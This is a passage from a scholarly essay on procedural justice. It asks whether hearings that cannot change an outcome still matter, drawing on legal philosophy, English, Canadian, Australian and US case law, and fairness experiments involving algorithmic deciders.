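The legal scholar D. J. Galligan thinks there is no such reason. Margaret Allars (1997), reviewing his book *Due Process and Fair Procedures*, explains that he regards no procedure as fair or unfair in itself. He sees hearings and rules of evidence as means of giving people the treatment that the law and other binding standards require. If a rule entitles someone to something, fair treatment means judging her case properly under that rule. If an official has discretion, fair treatment means considering the case reasonably and in good faith on the relevant factors.

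On Galligan's instrumental view, as Denise Meyerson describes it in *The inadequacy of instrumentalist theories of procedural justice*, a society that gives people legal rights also owes them whatever procedures are needed to protect those rights. If it can't afford them, that excuses the resulting mistakes but does not make them just. So if the 80 prisoners had a right to release, he would say that the prison service treated them unjustly. Richard Posner, an American former judge and Eric Posner's father, would instead minimize the combined cost of hearings and mistakes. If 200 hours of hearings cost society more than one mistaken refusal, he would cancel them.

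Galligan's view does not excuse a board that has closed its mind, either. Galligan asks whether the result was correct, and a result can be inevitable without being correct. If a prejudiced board would have refused a prisoner whatever he said, he may still have had a right to release. Galligan has to dismiss a complaint only when the person got the correct result and would have got it with or without a hearing.

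Galligan has a reasonable case for dismissing it. His critics say that a hearing shows respect for the person, but he doubts that respect depends on any particular procedure. An officer could respect Helen by reading her file carefully, applying the formula honestly and treating her like everyone else. Galligan also holds that people have a moral right to have the government consider them, so he can condemn an office that never opens the file. He accepts that a procedure can express a value, but thinks people should then judge the procedure by that value. When people tell researchers that they care about procedures more than results, Galligan suspects that further questions would have shown that they care about procedures because these lead to correct results.

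Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, also found it hard to see what moral harm an unfair procedure could do apart from the risk of a mistaken decision. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued that the rights to a lawyer, a jury and a speedy trial would lapse if abolishing them made verdicts fairer without serious side effects. One objection is that torture might then be acceptable if it produced more accurate verdicts, but Arneson can answer that the suffering a procedure causes also counts against it.

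Allars criticizes Galligan for rejecting theories of participation partly because nobody has shown empirically that participation promotes respect, when he admits that nobody can definitively measure how much procedures improve results either. Meyerson objects that no affordable procedure is perfectly accurate, so on Galligan's view every legal system violates people's procedural rights daily. She infers that procedures must have some value besides accuracy, since they are such a flawed means of achieving it. This inference is weak, because a thing can serve its only purpose imperfectly, as a smoke alarm does when it misses some fires. Meyerson therefore needs an independent account of the further value, and she proposes that officials should relate to people as equals, which includes listening to them attentively and showing goodwill.

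### Crummey's attack on the instrumental view

Conor Crummey, in *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* (2020), sets out the instrumental view premise by premise in order to find where it fails. He is arguing against an English rule under which judges normally have to turn away a challenge to an unlawful decision if the result would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The best defence of the rule, in his view, runs:

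1. The government has a legitimate interest in reducing frivolous court challenges.
2. Turning away challenges to flaws that made no difference will reduce them.
3. This is justifiable if it does not undermine the reason for having fair procedures.
4. The only reason for having fair procedures is that they lead to the right results.
5. Turning away a challenge does not undermine that reason if the flaw did not affect the result and the result was correct.

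Crummey doubts premise 2 but grants it for the sake of argument. He mainly disputes premise 4. If fair procedures have some other value, a correct result doesn't show that the flaw was harmless, and premise 5 no longer supports the rule.

Crummey asks whether an unfair procedure can wrong someone who gets the right result. In his example, a parole board refuses to hear a prisoner called John in person and tells him to write instead, although he is illiterate. The board releases him anyway. In another version, the board flips a coin to decide, and John is released. Crummey thinks John has a grievance in both versions.

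Most people would probably agree that the board wronged John by tossing a coin, but an instrumentalist could agree too. The board gave a man who deserved release an even chance of staying in prison, and it can wrong him by taking that risk even if he goes free. Unlike a risk score, a coin toss also ignores every fact about John. The example therefore doesn't show that the board wronged him by failing to listen.

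Crummey's tennis example is closer to a futile case. He imagines losing badly to Roger Federer, whose coaches have bribed the umpire. The tennis authorities reject his appeal because he would have lost anyway. Crummey thinks he would still have a complaint, and so would Federer.

Someone might object that a tennis match has no correct winner independent of how it is played, while a legal case often has a correct answer that even a corrupt official could reach. Crummey replies that people care how they get the right answer in law as well. He says he would feel uneasy if he learned that a stranger had bribed the council to approve his building plans, even if the council would probably have approved them without the bribe.

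Crummey offers two accounts of what is missing in such cases, one of which is participation. Citizens have more reason to regard the law as their own if they take part in applying it, and an official who announces a result without hearing from them leaves them out. He cites the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, who thought that to treat someone as a person, officials must at least ask for her views before they decide her case.

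The other account, which Crummey takes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, is about communication. A state that regards its citizens as equals has to show them this by declaring it in law and acting on it. Crummey draws a comparison with a driver who runs a red light, hits a car with a child in it and posts a cheque for the damage. The cheque may be for the right amount, but the other driver could reasonably stay angry until she also got an apology and an explanation. On this account, a board that refuses a prisoner an oral hearing wrongs him whether he would have won or lost, because either way it denies him acknowledgement as an equal citizen.

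That covers the 6,000 prisoners whose cases everyone knows are futile. But both accounts concern citizens and their government, so they give Helen little basis for objecting to a private bank. Calvin Alexander's case is also harder than John's. Crummey stipulates that a procedure is unfair if public law already recognises it as unfair, and he leaves open the case where a legislature changes the law, as Louisiana's did. His account of participation gives Alexander a reason to object to the new statute, but it doesn't show that the statute was unjust overall.

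Crummey claims only that the English rule is *pro tanto* unjust, which means unjust in one respect that other considerations might outweigh. These include saving the courts' time and sparing applicants the expense of repeating a process they can't win. He doesn't say how serious the injustice is, so his argument doesn't settle whether the prison service should spend 12,000 hours hearing 6,000 people whom it has no power to release.

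### Duff on being called to answer

The philosopher Antony Duff avoids the difficulty with John by choosing someone who deserves the bad result. In *What's So Special About the Criminal Trial?* (2023), Duff considers a guilty man whom a court convicts without telling him the charge promptly or giving him the time and legal help to prepare a defence. Because he is guilty, he was in no danger of a mistaken conviction. An instrumentalist can say that the court acted wrongly, since for all it knew he was innocent, but she has to deny that it wronged *him*. On her view, he has his procedural rights only "on the coattails of the innocent", as the 7,920 prisoners have theirs because of the 80.

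Duff thinks this fails to do justice to the guilty. He looks for an explanation in how English law treats defendants who become too ill to take part in a trial. A court may not convict such a person, even if he confessed before he fell ill and the evidence is conclusive. A jury can still decide whether he did the act, and the court can then send him to hospital or place him under supervision. Since the court can establish what he did and act on it without being able to convict him, a conviction must be more than a finding of fact.

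Part of the explanation is that a court condemns the person it convicts, and it makes no sense to condemn someone who can't understand the condemnation. Duff doesn't think this is enough, because it explains why the accused must understand the verdict but not why she must be able to take part in reaching it. He proposes that in a trial the court calls the accused to answer an accusation. Once the prosecution has produced persuasive evidence, she has a case to answer, and by convicting her the court asserts that she has failed to answer it. A court that prevented her from answering can't truthfully say that she failed, even if no answer would have changed the verdict.

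This loss doesn't depend on influence, on risk or on anyone's ignorance of how the case would end, but it occurs only when a decision accuses someone. When the bank refuses Helen, it predicts that she won't repay, which is unwelcome but not an accusation. In a parole decision, a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend doesn't condemn him, but a finding that he shows no remorse comes close, and he could fairly complain if nobody had let him reply. Indiana's automated notices about "failure to cooperate" were accusations in a fuller sense, since they blamed welfare applicants for something.

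People can have a right to answer charges without having a duty to do so. *Defendant Participation in the Criminal Process* argues that it is wrong to require defendants to take an active part in proceedings against themselves. Duff also defends the right to silence, although he thinks that in a decently just society people have a civic duty to answer well-founded charges. The court owes the accused an opportunity to answer and the means to use it.

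People other than the accused can lose something similar. Emanuela Ceva's *The many facets of procedural justice in legal proceedings* describes a rape victim whose attackers plead guilty to assault under a deal with the prosecution. Their sentence is similar to the usual one for rape, but the deal prevents her from telling a jury what happened, and she is distraught. Ceva thinks that legal proceedings give the people in them a standing they would not otherwise have, and that this matters whatever the result. The example involves more than a lost chance to speak, though, because the attackers were also convicted of the wrong crime.

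### Is a hopeless hearing a pretence?

A supporter of Galligan's view can answer the appeal to respect by arguing that a hearing that can't change the result is a pretence, and therefore disrespectful. Suppose a loan officer invites Helen in, listens for half an hour while she describes her illness, and then refuses the loan, as the formula always required. If he let her believe that her story might help, he deceived her and got her to reveal private and painful facts for nothing. The program would also have refused her, but without wasting her time.

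Institutions can also benefit from pretending to listen. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that organisations can gain deference by showing off procedures that change little in practice. A borrower who feels that the bank has heard her may be less inclined to complain about its formula, in which case the empty hearing would reduce the influence she still had.

This charge is hard to answer when the decider has already resolved to ignore the person. It fails when a refusal is nearly certain but the decider would change his mind for a good enough reason, because then his invitation to speak is honest. When a rule has settled the result, whether the charge holds depends on what the officer says. He could tell Helen at the start that he has to refuse the loan, and ask whether she would still like to explain what happened and hear why the bank uses the formula. She would be free to decline,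 and neither of them would be pretending.

A supporter of Galligan will ask what purpose such a conversation serves. It has instrumental value if the officer corrects Helen's file or reports her case to the people who set the formula, because he may then affect a later result. If he does neither, she has still received a truthful explanation and a reply to what she said.

Sarah Sorial quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who thought that a fair hearing should show a disappointed person that the officials cared about his interests and did not decide against him lightly. An officer with nothing to decide can't honestly show that he decided with care, but he can show that he understands why the result is hard on Helen. Some borrowers would find that worth a morning of their time and others wouldn't, which is a reason to offer the conversation but not require it.

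Software makes pretence much easier. A bank could put a chatbot in front of its scoring formula and have it ask Helen about her missed payments. The chatbot might reply that it understands how difficult her year must have been, then pass on a refusal the formula had produced before she typed anything. This chatbot is not a language-model decider, because it decides nothing. Unless the bank tells Helen that her answers can't affect the decision, it has deceived her just as the officer did, and it can do the same to every applicant at almost no cost.

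### What Frankfurt's cases show

Harry Frankfurt's famous examples seem to support the view that agency can survive a fixed result. In *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969), he used them to attack the principle that someone is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Kadri Vihvelin writes in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that few arguments in contemporary philosophy have had more influence.

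In the standard example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something, but will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. Yet Jones seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black hadn't been there.

Some decision subjects are in a similar position. Suppose a prisoner persuades a parole board to release her that afternoon, and nobody at the hearing knows that an official would otherwise have ordered her release at the same hour. Her argument was futile in the sense that she would have been released anyway, but the board released her because of what she said. If a scoring model had released her, she would have been just as free but would have played no part in her release. The futility objection is only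 about whether a response could have changed the result, so it leaves out whether the response brought the result about.

Most futile cases aren't like that, so the analogy fails. Frankfurt's argument works only if the circumstances that made Jones's action unavoidable played no part in producing it. Black was ready to intervene, but Jones brought about the result himself. When the bank refuses Helen, the formula that made the refusal unavoidable also produced it, while she was arguing for the opposite. She is more like Jones would be if he had been about to decide against Black's wishes and Black had overruled him.

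Another difference is that Frankfurt was asking when a person is responsible for his own action. The refusal was the bank's action, and Helen complains that she had no part in it. Even if responsibility doesn't require alternatives, as Frankfurt argues, it doesn't follow that she had any agency over what the bank did.

One reply to Frankfurt is more useful here. Black can step in only if Jones gives some early sign of deciding otherwise, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given that sign. So he did have an alternative, though a very slight one. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response.

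A person at a hopeless hearing has much more than a flicker of freedom, because she can still choose whether to deny the charge, admit it, apologise or refuse to take part. A guilty defendant who tells the truth about what he did deserves some credit for that, even if the evidence was already conclusive. If a program convicts him before he knows of the charge, he loses the chance to answer it in any of these ways. Frankfurt's cases suggest that his answer would be his own doing, even though the verdict was never in doubt. They don't show that anyone owes him the chance to give it, so a defender of such hearings still needs an argument like Duff's.

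### Does the listener have to be human?

If a response can have value without changing the result, a machine might be able to receive it. A program can record a correction or a complaint as well as a clerk can. Their usefulness depends on whether somebody with the power to change the file or the rule eventually acts on them.

A language model that decided cases and responded to good arguments could let a prisoner argue about how a rule applied to him, even if his own argument was hopeless. But Kristen Rundle, in *The Stakes of Procedural Fairness* (2016), understands public authority as a relationship between the people who hold it and the people subject to it. Without meaningful interaction between them, she argues, the person subject to authority becomes something "merely to be acted upon".

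In a parole system, the authority belongs to legislators and officials, even if a program makes the decisions. If they read what prisoners tell the program and answer for its replies, a conversation with it could be part of their relationship with the prisoners. If nobody in authority learns what the prisoners said, it is hard to see what relationship there is. Rundle's argument therefore requires people to be answerable for the hearing, but it doesn't clearly require one of them to conduct it.

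Whether a machine can convey equal standing depends largely on who else is heard by a human. If the state used a program to hear everyone's appeals, nobody could take it as a sign of low status, but prisoners could if officials heard taxpayers' appeals in person. Allars makes a related point about a tribunal that refuses to hear an appeal against a correct decision to stop someone's welfare benefit. She argues that the refusal may still do moral harm because the tribunal hears other people's appeals and has led everyone to expect a hearing. An apology is harder to automate. The letter from Crummey's careless driver matters because it shows that the driver understands what he did, which it would not show if his insurer's software had written and posted it without his knowledge.

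Duff's account is the best argument for having a human listen. The accused has to answer to her fellow citizens, and the court blames her in their name. A program could compare her story with the evidence, perhaps more accurately than a jury. But if it convicted her before any person had considered her answer, the court would be blaming her in the name of citizens who did not know what she had said.

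Judges and jurors are citizens, so when they listen to the accused, some of the people she has to answer to have heard her. Hardly any other citizens attend a given trial, so they already leave the listening to others, but if they left it to a program, none of the people she has to answer to would have heard her. This is a reason to have a human decide whether to convict. It is a weaker reason to have a human choose the sentence, and it doesn't apply to decisions about loans.

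## How do courts treat a hearing that would have made no difference?

When someone asks a court to overturn an official decision because nobody heard their side, the official often replies that a hearing would have changed nothing. This is the futility objection made about a human decider, and judges have long answered it. Some accept it as a reason why the official never owed a hearing. Others hold that the official broke the law by refusing one, but grant little or no remedy.

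Lawyers call this the difference between a right and a remedy. If a parole board wrongly refuses to hear a prisoner, it violates his right to a hearing. The remedy is what the court does for him afterwards, such as cancelling ("quashing") the decision, ordering the board to decide again, awarding money or declaring that the board acted unlawfully. A judge can refuse him every remedy and still think he had the right. The rules mostly bind public bodies, so they help a prisoner more than they help a borrower like Helen.

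### Why judges distrust the excuse

In 1990 the English Court of Appeal heard a challenge from Cotton, a probationary constable whom the Thames Valley police had dismissed. Lord Justice Bingham gave six reasons for being slow to accept that someone denied a hearing would have lost anyway. Four of them appear in *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board* (2025), a High Court judgment about a parole hearing. One is that what people confidently expect often fails to happen. Another is that a judge who predicts the result may end up deciding whether the official was right, which is not the judge's job. The other two are that appearances matter in this field and that nobody should lightly deny a right to be heard.

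Bingham's other two reasons were that it is hard to know what a person would have said if nobody let him say it, and that officials ought to stay open to argument. If courts excused officials whenever a hearing would have made no difference, then the more closed-minded the official was, the weaker a person's complaint would be. The Louisiana board members who reportedly refused anyone with a moderate score could defend themselves by arguing that no hearing would have changed their minds.

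Most of this casts doubt on whether a hearing really would have been futile. Another English judge, Robert Megarry, had made the same point in 1969, in a passage that the High Court of Australia quoted in *Nathanson v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). He wrote that legal history is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not".

Judges are stricter still about a decision-maker who appears biased. In *Al-Hasan*, a prison discipline case that Justice Edelman discusses in *Nathanson*, Lord Brown could not sensibly suppose that anyone else would have decided differently, but he had no doubt that the findings against the prisoners should be quashed. The US Supreme Court has held that a defendant can object to a biased judge "no matter what the evidence" against him.

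### Evidence the person never sees

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered the cases of three men under control orders, which restricted the liberty of people whom the Home Secretary suspected of involvement in terrorism. Judges reviewed the orders partly in closed hearings, where a lawyer called a special advocate represented each man. After seeing the secret evidence, the advocate needed the court's permission to communicate with him, so a man could lose without learning what he was alleged to have done.

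In an earlier case, Lord Brown had suggested an exception to the usual rules of fairness when a judge could be sure that the man had no possible answer to the secret evidence. According to the New Law Journal, a High Court judge later rejected this exception because it "confused procedure with substance". He held that even a guilty man was entitled to a fair trial.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed all three appeals. Macdonald (2009), in *New Judgment*, explains that the judges followed a European Court of Human Rights ruling. They held that a control order could not rest solely or decisively on material that the man subject to it had not seen even in summary. They also overruled any suggestion to the contrary in the earlier case.

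Lord Phillips, who gave the leading speech, did not find this obvious. In a passage that Crummey quotes as support for the instrumental view, he doubted that anyone could clearly separate a fair procedure from one that produces a fair result. He asked why the man had to know the case against him if knowing it could not affect the result. He answered that judges often can't be confident that disclosure would make no difference, that people resent being unable to influence the result, and that the public needs to see justice done instead of taking it on trust.

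The point about resentment still applies when the judge is right that the man has no answer. Disclosure would not give him any influence, but it would let him see why he lost. That is closer to the explanation Vredenburgh wants institutions to give than to a chance of winning.

### Osborn and the interest in taking part

The UK Supreme Court went further in 2013, when it decided three prisoners' cases together under the name *Osborn*. The Parole Board had refused each man a hearing in person and decided his case from the documents alone. Michael Osborn had gone back to prison on the day of his release, and disputed the official account of his conduct that day. John Booth had been serving a life sentence since 1981, and the Board told him it held hearings only where there was a realistic chance of release or a move to an open prison. James Reilly's record included an attempted assault on staff,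 which his solicitors described as flicking a sock in an officer's direction.

Such refusals were routine. In 2009–10 the Board considered 12,388 cases of prisoners recalled during fixed sentences and sent 145, about 1%, to an oral hearing. Lower courts had rejected Osborn's and Booth's claims, largely because they thought the disputed points would not have affected release.

Lord Reed, writing for the Supreme Court, held that fairness had required a hearing for all three. He accepted that hearings help a board to decide correctly, but thought that they also show respect for the person. Lord Hoffmann had said in *AF* that a hearing spares people a sense of injustice. Lord Reed thought people feel that injustice because they understand justice to include a procedure that respects them, and he quoted Waldron in support.

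He also cited an eighteenth-century judge who remarked that even God heard Adam before sentencing him. God already knew everything, so hearing Adam could not have improved the decision. If a prisoner should be heard even when the hearing cannot improve the decision, then a machine that never made mistakes would not remove the need for one.

Reed also rejected the Board's habit of asking whether a prisoner was likely to succeed. A man with learning difficulties may seem to have no chance because he can't write a persuasive letter. The hearing is where he could show that he has a case, so refusing it because his chances look poor is circular. A hearing can also affect things other than release, such as which courses he has to take before his next review.

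But Reed limited this interest to prisoners who have something relevant to say or, as the judgment also puts it, something useful to contribute. A prisoner who wants to talk about matters that have no bearing on the decision can't demand a hearing to do so.

Before the Supreme Court ruled, Osborn had his hearing, in November 2010, and the Parole Board again refused to release him. The Court still held that the Board's earlier refusal to give him a hearing was unlawful. In its *Annex E Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013), the Board accepted that it could no longer refuse a hearing on the ground that the disputed point would not materially affect the outcome.

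Reilly had a right to be heard whatever his chances, but the breach of that right did not by itself entitle him to damages. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) records that his claim for damages failed because nobody had argued that the breach deprived him of any liberty.

In 2020 the Supreme Court considered the case of Mr Pathan, a skilled worker who could stay in Britain only with a licensed employer as his sponsor. While he was applying to renew his permission, the Home Office revoked his employer's licence without telling him, then refused his application three months later. Nothing he said could have saved that application, but prompt notice would have given him time to look for another sponsor, which in lending would be called recourse. A majority of the judges held that the failure to tell him was unfair.

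### The "highly likely" test

Parliament moved in the opposite direction soon after *Osborn*. English judges could already refuse a remedy if satisfied that a fair procedure would inevitably have led to the same decision. Since April 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required them to refuse one if it is "highly likely" that the result for the applicant would have been much the same anyway.

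The High Court in *Brockie* sets out three changes to the law that the Court of Appeal has identified. Courts used to have discretion to refuse a remedy, but now they must refuse one unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. It no longer has to be inevitable that a hearing would have led to the same result. The result also need not be exactly the same, as long as it would not have been substantially different. A judge who sees at the outset that a claim fails this test must stop it from going ahead.

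The difference would matter for the 8,000 cancelled parole hearings in the earlier example. Each prisoner had a 1% chance of release, so refusal was not inevitable, and a court could have helped them all under the older test. If "outcome" means release, a 99% chance of refusal is presumably high enough to meet the new test. The court would then have to turn away all 8,000, including the 80 whom a hearing would have freed.

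Ministers said that people were using the courts to delay perfectly reasonable decisions. Crummey thinks the rule is unjust in at least one respect, and reports that of the 170 people and organisations who responded to the government's consultation, 132 opposed it and 17 agreed with it. The rule is based on the assumption that the main point of a fair procedure is its result. It does not make the official's conduct lawful, so a prisoner can be right that the board treated him unlawfully and still get no remedy from the court.

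The Court of Appeal has applied the section several times to flaws in planning decisions. In one case Lord Justice Coulson said judges must not shirk this duty when quashing a decision would waste time and public money. But judges have also said the threshold remains high. They are supposed to ask how much the error affected the decision the authority actually made, without guessing what it would have decided in a fair process.

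Some judges have also questioned what counts as the outcome. In a 2019 case that Crummey describes, a man had been convicted because someone else attended his trial using his name. The High Court held that the outcome of a criminal case includes the trial as well as the verdict. In *Stubbs*, a 2021 parole case, the judge treated an oral hearing as an important right in itself, even if it could not change the Board's release decision.

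### A prisoner with no realistic chance of release

Daniel Brockie was serving a 49-month sentence for breaching a restraining order, assaulting his former partner and damaging property. He left prison on licence in July 2022, absconded from his supervised hostel after nine days and stayed at large for 26 months before handing himself in.

In February 2025 a member of the Parole Board considered Brockie's case on the papers. Brockie had no lawyer at that point, had literacy and mental health problems, and had sent the Board nothing. The member refused to release him, mainly because he had absconded and had never done the work on domestic abuse that his licence required. The member also saw no reason for a hearing.

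His new solicitors then asked for a hearing. They argued that he had been unable to take part in a written process, and that his lawyer should be able to question the professionals managing him. They did not argue that a hearing might free him. A different member of the Board refused the request in March 2025. By the time the case reached court, his barrister was also arguing that a hearing would help to plan for his release, which was due when his sentence ended in October 2026.

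In his judgment that September, Judge Tindal thought there was "no realistic chance" of a hearing leading to Brockie's release. He nevertheless accepted that fairness can require an oral hearing purely so that a prisoner can take part. His main example was someone whose cognitive impairment or mental illness prevents him from taking part effectively in any other way. He said the likely effect on the result was still very important, but not the only consideration.

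On the facts, he was not persuaded that Brockie needed a hearing. Nobody disputed anything important, and it was clear what work Brockie had to do. By then, his solicitors had put every argument for a hearing in writing. Brockie would have participated enough if the second member had considered and answered their letter. Staff could plan for Brockie's release in the usual ways.

The Board's rules give a prisoner two decisions about a hearing, by different people, and require the second person to reach an independent view. Brockie won because the second member had not done this and had mostly repeated the first member's reasoning. When the solicitors said that Brockie had been unable to respond on paper, the second member answered only that the Board had told him of his right to do so. Tindal quashed the refusal and sent the request back to the Board, which remained free to refuse it again.

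Section 31(2A) did not stop him, because he could not say that a member who considered the request properly would very probably have refused it. He also explained that the section rarely defeats a prisoner who was entitled to a hearing, because the outcome that matters in such a case is the hearing itself, not release. A judge who finds that it was unfair to refuse a hearing can hardly add that the Board would probably have refused it even if it had acted fairly. The section is more likely to apply in a case like Brockie's, where fairness did not require a hearing and the fault lay in how the Board handled the request.

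Only Brockie's side was argued in court, because the Parole Board and the Ministry of Justice stayed neutral. Judge Tindal had to direct Brockie's barrister to some of the relevant cases, and he knew of no Court of Appeal guidance since *Osborn* on when the Board must hold an oral hearing. His answer on participation follows Lord Reed closely, but an opponent might have challenged him more on section 31(2A).

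People reviewing a machine's decisions could easily repeat the second member's mistake. In *Osborn*, Lord Reed criticised the Board for presuming that its decision on the papers was correct and then asking whether a hearing would change it. An official who checks a prisoner's score only for errors does the same thing. The prisoner gets a second check, but nobody has considered his side with an open mind.

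### Canada's unqualified right

Canada's Supreme Court gave the firmest answer in *Cardinal v Director of Kent Institution* (1985). Two prisoners suspected of taking part in a hostage-taking were in segregation at a prison in British Columbia. A review board recommended returning them to the general population, but the director refused without telling them his reasons or hearing their response.

Justice Le Dain held that denying someone a fair hearing always makes the decision invalid, whether or not a hearing would probably have changed it. He called the right to a hearing "independent" and "unqualified", and said that judges should not deny it based on speculation about the result. On this view, a person is owed a hearing for its own sake, however weak his case.

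The same Canadian court later declined to order a remedy in *Mobil Oil* (1994). It held that a regulator had treated an oil company unfairly by rejecting its application without a hearing. But the judges saw no point in sending the application back, because the law required the regulator to reject it whatever the company said.

### Australia's test of materiality

Australian judges usually ask whether the unfairness was *material*, meaning that it deprived the person of a realistic possibility of a different result. If it wasn't, the decision generally remains valid. The futility objection therefore has a greater legal effect in Australia than in England, where the same finding prevents the court from giving a remedy but the official's conduct is still unlawful.

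Narada Nathanson, a New Zealand citizen, lost his Australian visa while he was in prison for violent offences. He represented himself before a tribunal that could have restored it. The tribunal told him that recent changes to the government's instructions, which concerned violence against women and children, were minor and of little relevance to him. In closing, the minister's lawyer used the changes to argue that two incidents of violence against Nathanson's wife were extremely serious. Nobody had charged him over either incident, and the tribunal did not invite him to respond before relying on them.

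Two lower courts agreed that this was unfair but upheld the decision, because Nathanson had not shown what he would have said. He had already admitted the incidents, and his wife had written a letter supporting him. All six judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed with that outcome. Three of them held in a joint judgment that he only had to show, by "reasonable conjecture", that the result could have been different, and did not have to say how he would have used the lost opportunity. He or his wife might have explained the circumstances in a way that made the incidents look less serious.

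This makes the test easy to pass, but it still values a hearing for its chance of changing the result. In an earlier case, an applicant failed because the information the tribunal had overlooked was only marginally significant. Helen would probably fail too if a public body applied her bank's formula, because nothing she had to say could affect the formula's result, which leaves no basis for conjecture that a hearing could have changed it.

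Two of the judges wanted to protect people in that position better. Justice Gordon thought that some denials of a hearing are so serious that the person should not have to show any effect on the result. Justice Edelman argued that the materiality test rests on efficiency, a weaker value than human dignity, and should not override it. He complained that Nathanson had succeeded with a "quadruple might": there might have been things that he or his wife might have said that might have helped in a way that might have changed the result. Edelman thought the government should have to prove that the hearing could have made no difference.

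Edelman also recalled *Annetts v McCann*, which concerned an inquest into the death of a couple's child. The coroner's findings could not affect the parents' own legal rights, but the judges held that the parents were entitled to make submissions before any adverse finding about their child, because of what such a finding would mean to the family. The parents' interest was in having their say about the child. They could in principle influence the findings, but had nothing else to gain from them.

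### American damages and the need for a dispute

In *Carey v Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court treated the right to a hearing as separate from any loss caused by its denial. Schools in Chicago had suspended two pupils without a proper hearing, one because the principal thought he was smoking marijuana and the other because he wore an earring, which his school banned as a sign of gang membership. The Court held that if the schools would have suspended them anyway, the pupils could not get compensation for the time they missed. They could get compensation for distress caused by the lack of a hearing, but only if they proved it. Without such proof, they were entitled to nominal damages of no more than a dollar.

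The Court allowed the dollar because the right to a hearing does not depend on whether the person would have won. A supporter of the futility objection could accept all of this. The judges agreed that a person who would have lost anyway should not be compensated for the result. They also held that the school had wronged the student, and the objection does not deny that.

A year earlier, in *Codd v Velger*, the same court had held that some people have no right to a hearing in the first place. Velger, a former New York policeman, lost a later job after his new employer saw a file suggesting that he had once put a gun to his head in an apparent suicide attempt. He wanted a hearing because the report damaged his reputation. The Court refused because he had never claimed that the report was substantially false. This kind of hearing was meant to let him clear his name, and without a factual dispute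 there was nothing to decide.

Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that a hearing can matter even when the facts are clear, because it also helps to decide what should follow from them. If Nadia and Helen's lender were a public body, the majority's approach would give Nadia something to be heard about, because she says that her recorded missed payment is a mistake. It would offer Helen little, because she accepts that she missed two payments and wants to explain that she was in hospital. Stevens would see a point in hearing Helen if the lender had any discretion.

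The Supreme Court applied a similar idea to a statute in *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v Doe* (2003). Connecticut put people convicted of sexual offences on a public register, and Doe wanted a hearing to show that he was not currently dangerous. The Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to one, because the statute based registration on conviction alone and he would have stayed on the register even if he had proved his claim.

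This reasoning would be a serious obstacle for Calvin Alexander. American prisoners have no general constitutional right to parole, so he might not get as far as asking for a hearing. If he did, Louisiana could reply that its law makes eligibility depend on the TIGER score, so nothing else he wants to prove is relevant. He would face a similar problem in England if Parliament passed such a law, because Lord Reed's condition is that a prisoner must have something relevant to say. He could still argue that the prison had recorded his age at first arrest wrongly, because that fact affects the score, but he could not rely on anything he had done in prison to change.

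## Do people value a say that cannot change the outcome, and does it count if a machine listens?

Lord Phillips and Lord Reed defended hearings partly by describing how people feel when they don't get one. Psychologists have tested claims like these since the 1970s, first with human decision-makers and more recently with machines.

Most of the experiments measure *perceived fairness*, which is how fair people say a procedure is. A high rating doesn't show that the procedure is fair, or that anyone would give something up to have it. Galligan suspected that people value procedures mainly for their results. To answer him, an experiment also has to separate how much people value being heard from how much they value a better chance of the right result.

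### Speaking too late

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether people value a say that cannot change the outcome. They gave 179 students a task and a goal for how much of it to do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others only after it was fixed, and the rest not at all.

Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure fairest, as one would expect if people want influence. But students who spoke after it was set still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, although neither group could influence the goal.

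The usual explanation, according to *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), is that a chance to speak acknowledges a person's agency and her membership of the community. Asking for a student's opinion treats her as someone whose opinion is worth having, even if the goal stays the same. This is close to Waldron's reason for giving people hearings.

Another possible explanation is that speaking made students feel more in control, even when they spoke too late to affect the decision. Lind and his co-authors found that this feeling explained some, but not all, of the increase in perceived fairness.

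This is fairly good evidence that people respond to something besides influence over the outcome. It is weaker evidence that they value a say they know to be useless, because some of the students may have felt that theirs could change it. A work goal in an experiment also matters much less than a prison term.

Giving people a say can also make them feel worse treated. The psychologist Robert Folger found in 1977 that a voice could reduce people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. But he also described a *frustration effect*, in which people whose say seems to be a sham end up angrier than if they had never had one. Speaking raises their hopes for the hearing, and realising that nobody was listening gives them a new reason to feel insulted. Chen and his co-authors cite a related 2002 finding by Avery and Quiñones that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair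 to people who had little prospect of affecting the decision.

These results are compatible if having a say after the decision helps only when people believe that someone is taking it seriously. A loan officer who tells Helen before he listens that she can't change the decision might leave her feeling better treated, while one who lets her hope she can risks making her angrier than the program would have. So the moral objection to pretending to listen has some psychological support, but only for pretences that people see through, since Helen might go home satisfied if she never found out.

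Chen and his co-authors also cite research showing that being denied a voice is especially aggravating to people who expect to have one. Prisoners in Louisiana used to see people with moderate scores go before the board, so losing the hearing may feel worse to them than to people who never had one. Their expectations help explain how strongly they are likely to resent the new law, but don't establish whether it wrongs them.

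### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether a hearing also makes a machine's decision seem fairer. In September 2020, they had 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population, each read one story about a man called John Smith, who loses in every version. John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera in one version and bail on a drugs charge in another. In the third, he is waiting to be sentenced for manslaughter.

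The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

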